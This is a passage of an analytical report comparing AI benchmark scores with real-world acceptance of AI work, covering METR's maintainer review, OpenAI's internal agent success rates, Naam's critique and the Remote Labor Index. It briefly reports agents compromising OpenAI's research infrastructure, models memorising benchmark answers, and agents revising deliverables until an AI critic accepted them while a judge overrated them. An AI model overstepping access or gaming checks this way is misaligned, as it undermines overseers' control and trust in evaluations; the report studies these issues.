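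The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR used only those 265 in its main analysis and assumed the maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub as they normally would and either accepted it or asked for revisions. They did not know which changes came from AI, although METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed. They saw the same issue several times with different solutions, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

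Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%.

### A clear gap in level and a doubtful one in growth

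On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

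Approval also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. METR calls this only suggestive evidence, and its variations on the analysis support that caution.

| Version of the analysis | Shortfall in growth under maintainer review (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 9.6 | 5.5 |
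| Without the human baseline | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Dividing by the human baseline of 0.68 makes every approval rate, and therefore the growth in approval, 47% larger. Test scores don't change, because all the human changes had passed the tests. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year, and approval by about 12.5 before the adjustment and 18.4 after it. The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers reject good human and good AI code equally often. But the baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. A true baseline of 55% would cut the gap between growth in test scores and growth in adjusted approval to about 5 points a year, and one of 81% would raise it to about 13. METR's standard error of 5.5 leaves out this uncertainty,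 but including it would raise the error only to about 5.8.

Restricting the sample to models that led the field when they came out removes just one model, GPT-5, and more than halves the shortfall. The average gap also falls, from 24.2 points to 20.6, which means that GPT-5's own gap must have been about 39 points. METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. GPT-5 came out late in the period, so one model with an unusually large gap makes the gap seem to grow. (The standard error of 12.1 looks too large, since dropping one model of five should only raise it to about 6. The shortfall isn't significant either way.)

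The differences between projects are more troubling. In scikit-learn, approval grew faster than test scores, while in Sphinx and pytest it grew much more slowly. The results for scikit-learn and Sphinx differ by 33.5 points a year, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the cause could be the project or the reviewer. For generalising to other projects, this is effectively a sample of three. The three shortfalls average 11 points a year, but they vary so much that the standard error of that average is nearly 12.

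METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The shortfall in growth was again about 10 points a year, so the shortfall doesn't come only from maintainers being fussy about the last details.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

All of these shortfalls are in percentage points, and the choice of scale can decide the verdict. METR's averages and growth rates imply the following start and end points for its two trend lines, with approval adjusted for the human baseline:

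| | June 2024 | September 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 33% | 69% | |
| Approval rate | 17% | 40% | |
| Gap in points | 16 | 29 | Widens |
| Ratio of test score to approval | 1.9 | 1.7 | Narrows slightly |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.9 | 1.2 | Widens |

The conclusion changes if the gap is measured as a ratio, since the gap then narrows a little. The human baseline can't affect this result because it changes the ratio by the same factor at both dates.

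The ratio is easier to interpret when inverted, as the share of test-passing code that maintainers accept. Averaged over the five models, that share was about 57% after the adjustment. If it had been 57% for every model, the gap would still have widened by about 12 points a year, because the later models produced more test-passing code for maintainers to reject. METR measured a widening of 9.6 points a year. The headline result therefore doesn't imply that the quality of test-passing code declined, and is compatible with a slight improvement.

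A constant share would still be a problem for forecasts, because a model that passed every test would reach only 57% of the human baseline's approval rate. It could then improve only by writing better code.

The gap also widens in log-odds, but by less than it appears to in percentage points. Test scores gained about 1.5 and maintainer approval about 1.2. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, this difference in growth is about one standard error, with or without the human baseline, compared with 1.7 for the shortfall in points. If the success curve is equally steep under both standards, these gains make γ about 0.8, so the real-work horizon would take about 25% longer to double than the benchmark horizon.

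### Horizons of 50 minutes and 8 minutes

METR also converted the results to time horizons, using estimates of how long each issue would take a person:

| Model | Issues passing the tests (of 95) | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
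| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

The difference in growth is largest on this scale. Lines fitted to the two columns of horizons show the horizon doubling about every 4 months when code is judged by tests and about every 14 months when it is judged by maintainers. Taken at face value, this gives a γ of about 0.3, and the deployment discount would nearly quadruple every year.

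METR warns strongly against taking the difference in doubling times at face value. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 months shorter under maintainer review to 158 months longer. Most of the issues fall within a narrow range of lengths, and approval is below 50% even on fairly short ones, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data to reach 50% approval. A few more or fewer approvals can then move a horizon from 2 minutes to 4, a full doubling. Excluding GPT-5 reduces the doubling time under maintainer review from 14 months to about 8.

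The evidence for a gap in level is stronger than for slower growth. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, maintainer review shortens the horizon about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, which would be a delay of nine or ten months at the current pace of the benchmark trend. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a tenfold gap would take 10 to 20 months to make up if it stayed constant, but METR's data can't establish that it does.

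### Did approval rise at all?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* interprets the same results far more pessimistically. It compares three possible trends in the approval rates alone, using leave-one-out cross-validation. This removes each model in turn, fits the trend to the other four and measures the error in predicting the missing one. A flat trend predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line. The post concludes that AI models had not become better programmers for over a year.

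If that were right, the gap would be widening about as fast as it could, because all of the recent progress on tests would be worthless to maintainers. But five data points can't support the conclusion, and the method puts a rising line at a disadvantage here because, unlike a flat line, it has a slope that can be wrong. Four of the models came out within seven months of one another, and the fifth came out eight months before the rest. When the oldest model is left out, the rising line has to be extended backwards over a period longer than the one it was fitted to. Any miss there counts about six times as much as it would in an ordinary fit.

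The claim about the past year rests on the four later models. If approval had kept rising by 18 points a year throughout, it would have risen about 11 points over the seven months those models cover. With 95 issues per model, the standard error of the growth rate over that period is about 14 points a year, so a study like this would detect the rise only about a quarter of the time. The test scores of the same four models rose by only 12 issues out of 95. The post appeared in March 2026, when the newest model in the data was more than five months old, as the blogger partly acknowledges.

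Over the whole period, approval rose by more than three standard errors if the only error comes from luck in which issues each model got right. This is fairly strong evidence that the later models in this sample wrote more acceptable code than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence that approval rose steadily is weaker, because GPT-5 is about 12 points below the fitted line. If models generally vary that much, the standard error of the growth rate is at least 8 points a year, and with only five models, a rise of 18 points a year is no longer significant. In the newsletter that announced the post, Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the blogger admits to describing anything that only slightly resembles a positive trend as no trend.

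Some progress also doesn't show up in approval rates. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same approval rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the older model's code failed the tests, the newer model's code failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. If models usually learn to write working code a generation before they learn to write tidy code, maintainers' approval lags test scores, and some of the widening of the gap would be temporary. But three model releases are too few to establish this pattern.

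### One attempt and no feedback

METR doesn't see the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments from the maintainer and revise the code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, such as ignoring a project's standards. Part of the 24 points could therefore disappear without any new model. The growth rate would change only if newer models benefited more from such help than older ones. That seems likely enough, but nobody tested it here.

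The maintainers also had no access to the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. METR told them to disregard missing tests, which favored the AI. The issues were small, and the accepted human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average.

A bigger worry is that the tests may reject good code. METR assumed that they never do, and supported this by having maintainers look at 31 changes that had failed. The maintainers found valid code on only 1 of the 27 issues involved. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those flawed problems make up about one in six of all the problems in the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution under another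 name would fail.

Flawed tests could distort the growth rate. As models improve, the problems they still fail are increasingly those with flawed tests, so a growing share of their "failures" may be code that a maintainer would accept. METR's correction for wrongly rejected code uses one error rate for all five models, so it can't account for this increase. Counting the acceptable code as approved would raise approval most for the newest models and reduce the shortfall in growth.

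Memorisation probably has the opposite effect. OpenAI found that recent models from three companies could reproduce some of the benchmark's original fixes or problem descriptions. It also found that models were more likely to pass on problems they had seen in training. Knowing the unstated function name helps a model pass the tests but doesn't make its code more useful. If newer models have memorised more, this alone would widen the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments.

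### The smaller study of August 2025

In a similar, earlier comparison, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions in detail and judged that none could be merged without changes.

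Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If maintainers accept 37% of test-passing AI code, roughly the unadjusted share in the later study, they would reject all four about 16% of the time, so the two results are compatible. The issues in the earlier study were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, and the staff counted missing tests and documentation as failures.

This study tested only one model, so it could not measure growth, but it did express the gap as working time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing solution acceptable. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue, so the repair would take about a third as long as doing the whole job by hand. The estimate is very rough, but repair time can show progress that a yes-or-no verdict would miss, because it can fall from one model to the next even while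 every solution is still unacceptable.

METR saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, testing and style. It thought these might be improving about as fast as core functionality, but from a lower level. It expected that whether the gap lasts would depend a lot on whether AI judges can grade these qualities well enough for companies to train models on them.

### Evidence from 2026 models

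Nobody seems to have repeated the March study with newer models. The closest thing is a benchmark designed to automate maintainers' judgement, launched in June by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and specified what would make them reject a solution. A solution that breaks any of these rules scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets, some checked by programs and others by an AI model.

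The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The second edition, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October with larger tasks and 43% more rules that can cause a solution to fail. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 45.5%. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria between editions, so the June and October scores don't give a growth rate.

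Cognition scored the same models on the second edition and on the one before it, which Epoch AI, an outside group, describes in *FrontierCode 1.1*. Opus 5.5 dropped by 9 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 dropped by 26.5, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Kimi K3 also lost more in log-odds, about 1.3 against 0.4. If stronger models generally lose less when the standard rises, γ could be above 1 and the gap would narrow as models improve. This is only a hint, because the second edition's tasks are also larger, and both editions measure acceptability without comparing it with tests alone.

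Research on code quality suggests that the gap is roughly constant as a ratio. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl et al., 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, and an older DeepSeek model with a newer one. On a subset of SWE-bench, the number of issues solved rose from 108 to 133 for Claude and from 79 to 133 for DeepSeek. On the issues that both generations solved, programs that look for security, reliability and maintenance problems found no consistent improvement. If those programs measured what maintainers care about, the accepted share of test-passing code would have stayed about the same. But they are a crude substitute, since for most issues one of the two main programs found no difference between the old model's code and the new one's.

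Real merge rates are no better as a substitute. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found them flat across five model upgrades in 2026, but 95% of the sampled changes were merged by their own submitters.

A proper repeat could be small. Adding one model from late 2026 to METR's five, on the same 95 issues, would cut the standard error of the growth difference from 5.5 points a year to about 3, because the new model would be much newer than the others. The same maintainers would have to review old and new code together. Choosing the issues would be harder, since the newest models pass most of SWE-bench Verified and have probably seen many of the answers.

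*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements from maintainers' real review comments into tests, and scores them separately from the tests of whether the code works. Many solutions that worked still broke the reviewers' requirements. Researchers could use it to get both scores for models from several years without recruiting maintainers each time. But AI companies could train on these tests too, so maintainers would still need to check occasionally that code which passes them is acceptable.

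## Records of agents working inside AI companies

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed code that AI had written for a benchmark, not for a project that needed it. AI companies can observe, month after month, how agents do on work that their own staff want done. Their records would show directly whether success on real tasks keeps up with benchmark scores if the work stayed the same, but staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve.

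OpenAI has published the most detailed records, in two 2026 reports on its own researchers. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September) covers success rates from January to July, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November) has figures up to October.

### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate a case in several steps before giving a verdict, to review tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. For each task, the classifier estimated how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, grouped the rest by estimated human time, and calculated a success rate for each group. The trend chart in the September report also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

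Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes makes the recorded work more clear-cut than the actual work. Suppose 30% of tasks have uncertain outcomes, and agents' success rate on them stays at 10%. If success on the other tasks rises from 23% to 46%, overall success rises from 19% to 35%, and the gain in log-odds is a fifth smaller than on the other tasks.

The classifier's mistakes could have the opposite effect. If it misjudges one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true rise in the success rate from 16% to 45% looks like a rise from 23% to 46%. The true gain in log-odds is about 1.4, but the measured gain is 1.05. Mistakes are harder to correct for if their rate changes over time, as it may if stronger agents produce more convincing failures. METR's maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed its tests, and a classifier could easily miss the same faults.

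The estimates of human time are also uncertain. When METR's researchers estimated task lengths, Barry thought 80% of their estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. OpenAI's groups each span only a factor of 2, so errors of that size would put many tasks in the wrong group. This would make success seem to fall more gradually with task length than it does.

### Success rates from March to October

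The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates from the November report:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates count only tasks that agents finished without human help. The September report also counted successes with human help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The two reports' success rates therefore don't form a single trend.

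Agents' unassisted success rate can rise simply because people help them less. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents complete 23 alone and 27 with help, but would have completed 9 of those 27 anyway. If researchers stop helping, the unassisted success rate rises from 23% to 32% with no improvement in the model. This may have happened to some extent at OpenAI. By October, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four for more than two-thirds of its researchers, which leaves them less time to watch each one.

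Success also varies with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The difference is 2.4 in log-odds. If the tasks were equally long and β were 0.6, the horizon for checking training runs would be about 16 times the horizon for inference code. A single figure for "real work" hides differences between kinds of work that are as large as many of the gaps between benchmarks and real work.

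In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and allows for human direction, it is compatible with an unassisted success rate of 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, which would be poor for a system meant to work alone.

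The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents have improved somewhat at the parts of research that are harder to check, but we can't estimate a growth rate from a few recollections.

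### Money, code and experiments

Agents' activity has grown much faster than their success rates. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in mid-August, and by October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day.

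Spending rose steeply in late July. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers quickly found uses for a better model. But spending can also rise because a model is more expensive or because agents keep working on tasks they eventually fail.

OpenAI's researchers also contributed code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that computing power for experiments had also grown significantly. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Code and experiments could therefore multiply without research speeding up as much. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

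Researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for less technical help, which is a better sign that agents are doing useful work. Posts in one of the company's main internal support channels fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents had apparently taken over work that colleagues used to do, but the drop in posts can't be converted into a time horizon.

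### A growth rate from four percentages

The four success rates allow a rough check on whether progress on real work is keeping up with progress on benchmarks. The calculation below is this report's, not OpenAI's. It uses METR's formula, which divides the gain in log-odds by β to get the number of times the horizon has doubled.

On two-to-four-hour tasks, the log-odds of success rose from −1.21 to −0.16, a gain of 1.05. If β is 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, that gain equals about 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the gain was 1.28, or one doubling every 3.3 months at the same β. The benchmark doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues is between these two.

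The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Doubling time from two-to-four-hour tasks | Doubling time from four-to-eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 0.8 | 5.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 1.0 | 6.7 months | 5.5 months |

A β close to 0.6 fits METR's measurements. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.56. With that value, the two-to-four-hour tasks give a doubling time of 3.8 months. But success may not fall with task length in the same way on OpenAI's internal work.

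The comparison can also be made in log-odds. With a β of 0.6, seven months of METR's benchmark trend would raise the log-odds of success by about 1.17 on tasks of any fixed length. OpenAI's two gains average almost exactly 1.17, so its records, taken at face value, show a constant gap between benchmarks and real work.

The close match is partly luck. If each percentage had a standard error of 5 points, the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks would have a standard error of about 0.35. A doubling time of three or six months would then be only one standard error from the estimate. Large samples would reduce this error, but not the errors caused by the classifier's mistakes or by changes in the tasks.

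### Naam's case for a widening gap

Naam used OpenAI's November figures to reach the opposite conclusion. He also used Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name. Google had found that agents were automating some components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but weren't significantly accelerating the whole process.

Naam compared 80% horizons on the companies' internal tasks with benchmark-based horizons for matching models. His ratios imply approximately these horizons:

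| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based 80% horizon of the matching model | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |

The two companies have similar internal horizons, which makes a large gap in level more credible. Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these compare the internal horizons with an estimated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. His ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114.

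The benchmark-based horizons come from scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale. A conversion of this kind fits a line to the ECI scores and the logarithms of the horizons for models that have both a score and a horizon measured by METR. The line then gives an estimated horizon for any other model with an ECI score.

The conversion gives plausible results for the matching models. With a β of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate of 26.7 hours is more doubtful because it corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, far beyond the range in which METR's earlier suite gave reliable results.

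Naam's claim about growth relies only on OpenAI's data, because Google's ratios are for a single date. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At the current pace, benchmark horizons would have slightly more than doubled in those four months. If the internal horizon had not grown at all, the gap would have doubled too.

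Security measures at OpenAI may have slowed growth in those months. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and in August it required Astra to run in environments with higher security. Teams had to reorganise their work, and agents may have failed more often because they could no longer access what they needed. OpenAI reports the effect on training but not on coding agents' success, so this explanation is uncertain.

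### Why 50% and 80% success give different answers

Naam's slow growth and the rapid growth calculated above can both be consistent with OpenAI's data, because they describe different levels of reliability. The calculation assumed the same β in March and October, but the success rates suggest that β fell. The longer group of tasks is one doubling longer than the shorter group, so the drop in log-odds of success between them is a rough estimate of β. That drop was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October.

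Fitting METR's curve to the two groups at each date gives a 50% horizon that rose from 51 minutes to 133 and an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Like the earlier check, this is a new calculation. Its October figure for the 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios.

| Measure | Doublings, March to October | Doubling time | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark trend | 1.9 | 3.6 months | |
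| Two-to-four-hour tasks, β fixed at 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 months | 0.9 |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks, β fixed at 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 months | 1.1 |
| 50% horizon, β estimated at each date | 1.4 | 5.0 months | 0.7 |
| 80% horizon, β estimated at each date | 0.4 | 19 months | 0.2 |

All the real-work estimates in the table come from the same four percentages. Depending on the measure, the gap stays constant, widens moderately, or widens almost as fast as benchmark horizons grow.

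The estimates differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The gain in log-odds was 1.28 on the longer tasks and 1.05 on the shorter ones, so it fell by 0.23 for each halving of task length. If that pattern continued down to 12-minute tasks, almost no gain would remain. The 80% horizon depends on tasks of about that length, while the 50% horizon is much closer to the lengths at which agents visibly improved.

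However, 12 minutes is far shorter than the tasks in either group, so small errors in the success rates greatly change the estimate. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the doubling time of the 80% horizon would have been under five months instead of 19. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would allow a better estimate.

The internal 80% horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates on METR's tasks change little with task length. If internal tasks are similar, monthly estimates will be noisy, but even a modest real improvement should have lengthened the 80% horizon quickly. If better data confirm that the horizon barely moved, that will be stronger evidence for Naam's view than the same result at longer task lengths.

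Such a stall could come from failures that a better model can't prevent, such as an agent lacking permission to use a system. Better models would then complete more long tasks, but a minority of tasks at every length would still fail. An employer who needs high reliability would see little progress, while one who can catch and tolerate failures would see gains nearly as fast as those on benchmarks.

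### Impossible tasks, Anthropic's lead and the choice of index

Naam answers three criticisms in an addendum. The most serious is that some of the recorded tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, the impossible tasks make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter.

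A constant share of impossible tasks lowers the level of the real-work trend without slowing its growth, but a rising share does slow it. If the share rose from 10% to 15% between June and October, the 80% horizon would lose about 1.2 doublings, slightly more than it would gain in four months at the benchmark rate. The 50% horizon would lose only about 0.2. Such a rise could therefore produce the stall that Naam describes, even if the agents had improved as fast as the benchmarks suggest.

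Such tasks should count against AI only if a skilled person would have finished them, for example by asking a question. METR made this distinction in its maintainer study by including human-written code. OpenAI could do something similar by giving researchers a sample of the tasks that its agents failed.

Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. That could partly explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use an estimate for the frontier as a whole. It would explain little of the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with the benchmark results of a matching model. If Naam used the same internal horizons in both comparisons, switching to the frontier estimate raises the ratios by a factor of about four, or seven months of progress at the current pace.

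Records from Anthropic would help settle the point, but Naam complains that the company has published much less detail and made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its study of Anthropic's research. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic does report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and longer tasks count for more in the percentage.

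The rise is very large, but Claude's share of the work would grow if staff gave it more tasks, even if its success rate stayed the same. Claude also produced some of the ratings itself. The increase could reflect a real jump in ability or the rapid adoption of abilities Claude already had, and either would be compatible with a constant gap between benchmarks and real work.

Naam's critics also question the ECI because it combines many benchmarks, whereas METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks, so the best model on one may not be the best on the other. This matters for individual models, but it can't easily explain a 33-fold gap. If the conversion extended three doublings beyond the measured models and its slope were wrong by 10%, the estimated horizon would be off by about 23%. The same error would change a doubling time of 3.6 months by about 0.4 months, which is far too little to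 explain a stalled internal horizon.

### What researchers choose to delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, which is a problem for both Naam's argument and the calculations that favour a constant gap. OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, so the higher success rates could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

Researchers may delegate harder work as agents improve, which would make success rates understate progress. Comparing only tasks that take humans about the same time removes part of this bias, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a quarter of October's two-to-four-hour tasks were of a kind that nobody would have given to an agent in March, and that agents succeeded on only 20% of them. Since the overall success rate was 46%, agents must then have succeeded on about 55% of the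 other tasks. The log-odds of success on those familiar tasks would have risen by 1.4 from March to October, which implies a doubling time of three months if β is 0.6.

Researchers may also learn which tasks suit agents and give them more of those, which inflates measured progress. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, with Udinmwen's success rates of 79% for checking training runs and 25% for inference code. If the share of checks rose from 20% to 39%, overall success would rise from 36% to 46% without any improvement on either. In log-odds, that rise is two-fifths of the gain OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour tasks.

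OpenAI's September report contains signs of both biases. Researchers were delegating longer, higher-level tasks, which tends to lower success rates. But technical help and monitoring runs were among the uses of agents that grew most notably from January to August, and agents are very good at checking training runs. OpenAI measured these uses by the amount of text the agents produced, not the number of tasks, so the figures don't show how much these changes affected success rates.

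Changes in what researchers delegate could distort the 80% horizon in particular. A researcher who used to ask for five small fixes may now give an agent the whole job. The easy fixes then become part of a longer task, and the short requests that remain may be unusually hard. Success rates would stagnate on short tasks and rise on long ones, even if the agents had improved equally on both. OpenAI's four percentages suggest this pattern.

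OpenAI could reduce these problems without a new experiment by publishing success rates for each kind of work and averaging them with fixed weights. This would remove the effect of a shift from inference code to training-run checks, but it would not correct for changes in difficulty within each kind of work. A better test would be to save the files and instructions from a random sample of March's requests and run the October agents on them. The same classifier could then rate both sets of results, and researchers could check some of the ratings. Interventions would be harder to reproduce, because an old record contains only the answers to questions the old agent asked.

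## Tests built from paid professional work

A fixed set of jobs avoids the problem of staff changing what they delegate, because every model gets the same work. Since 2025, several groups have built such sets from paid work. In the best-known ones, human experts grade the results.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. They include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the company and the Center for AI Safety started with 550 projects and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. They left out physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search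 ranking. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $630.

An AI agent gets the brief and the client's files, and delivers its work once. Three reviewers compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

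Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but because nearly all the AI work failed, agreement would be high even by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time.

### From six projects to 38

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2% by February 2026. In July, Import AI (2026) reported a jump with three newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives their rates as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

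Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher, at 16.1%, but it covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If the model had failed all the missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

Before these results, the best RLI score had risen only from 2.5% to 4.2%, which looked like stagnation. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* described it as having barely moved by mid-2026. That was true in percentage points. In log-odds the gain was 0.53, but the standard error was about as large, so the data were consistent with both fast progress and none. By July the log-odds gain since launch was 2.0, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.9.

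Part of that gain came from better testing conditions. Agents in the original runs had one hour and $30 per project. The July runs allowed up to 24 hours, access to more than 30 professional applications and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. More than a third of the failures in the original analysis involved incomplete work, and more than a sixth involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. Extra time and a critic could fix many of these failures without a better model.

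Nobody has published results for the old models under the new conditions, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the new conditions alone doubled the odds of success, they would account for about 0.7 of the 2.0 gain.

### An AI judge that overrates newer models

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on four older models, so that the judge's acceptance rate was about 3%, close to the reviewers' 3.3%. Then it applied the same judge to two newer models.

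| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The newer models gained about 2 in log-odds when the machine judge rated their deliverables, but only 0.7 and 1.0 when people rated the same deliverables. Human-judged quality therefore grew only a third to a half as fast. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in which projects the models got right.

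The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work requires skills that the AI workers lack. A reviewer has to open each file in the right application and inspect it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge looking only at the picture would miss. The new AI critic may have made the problem worse, because agents kept revising their work until it passed the critic's review.

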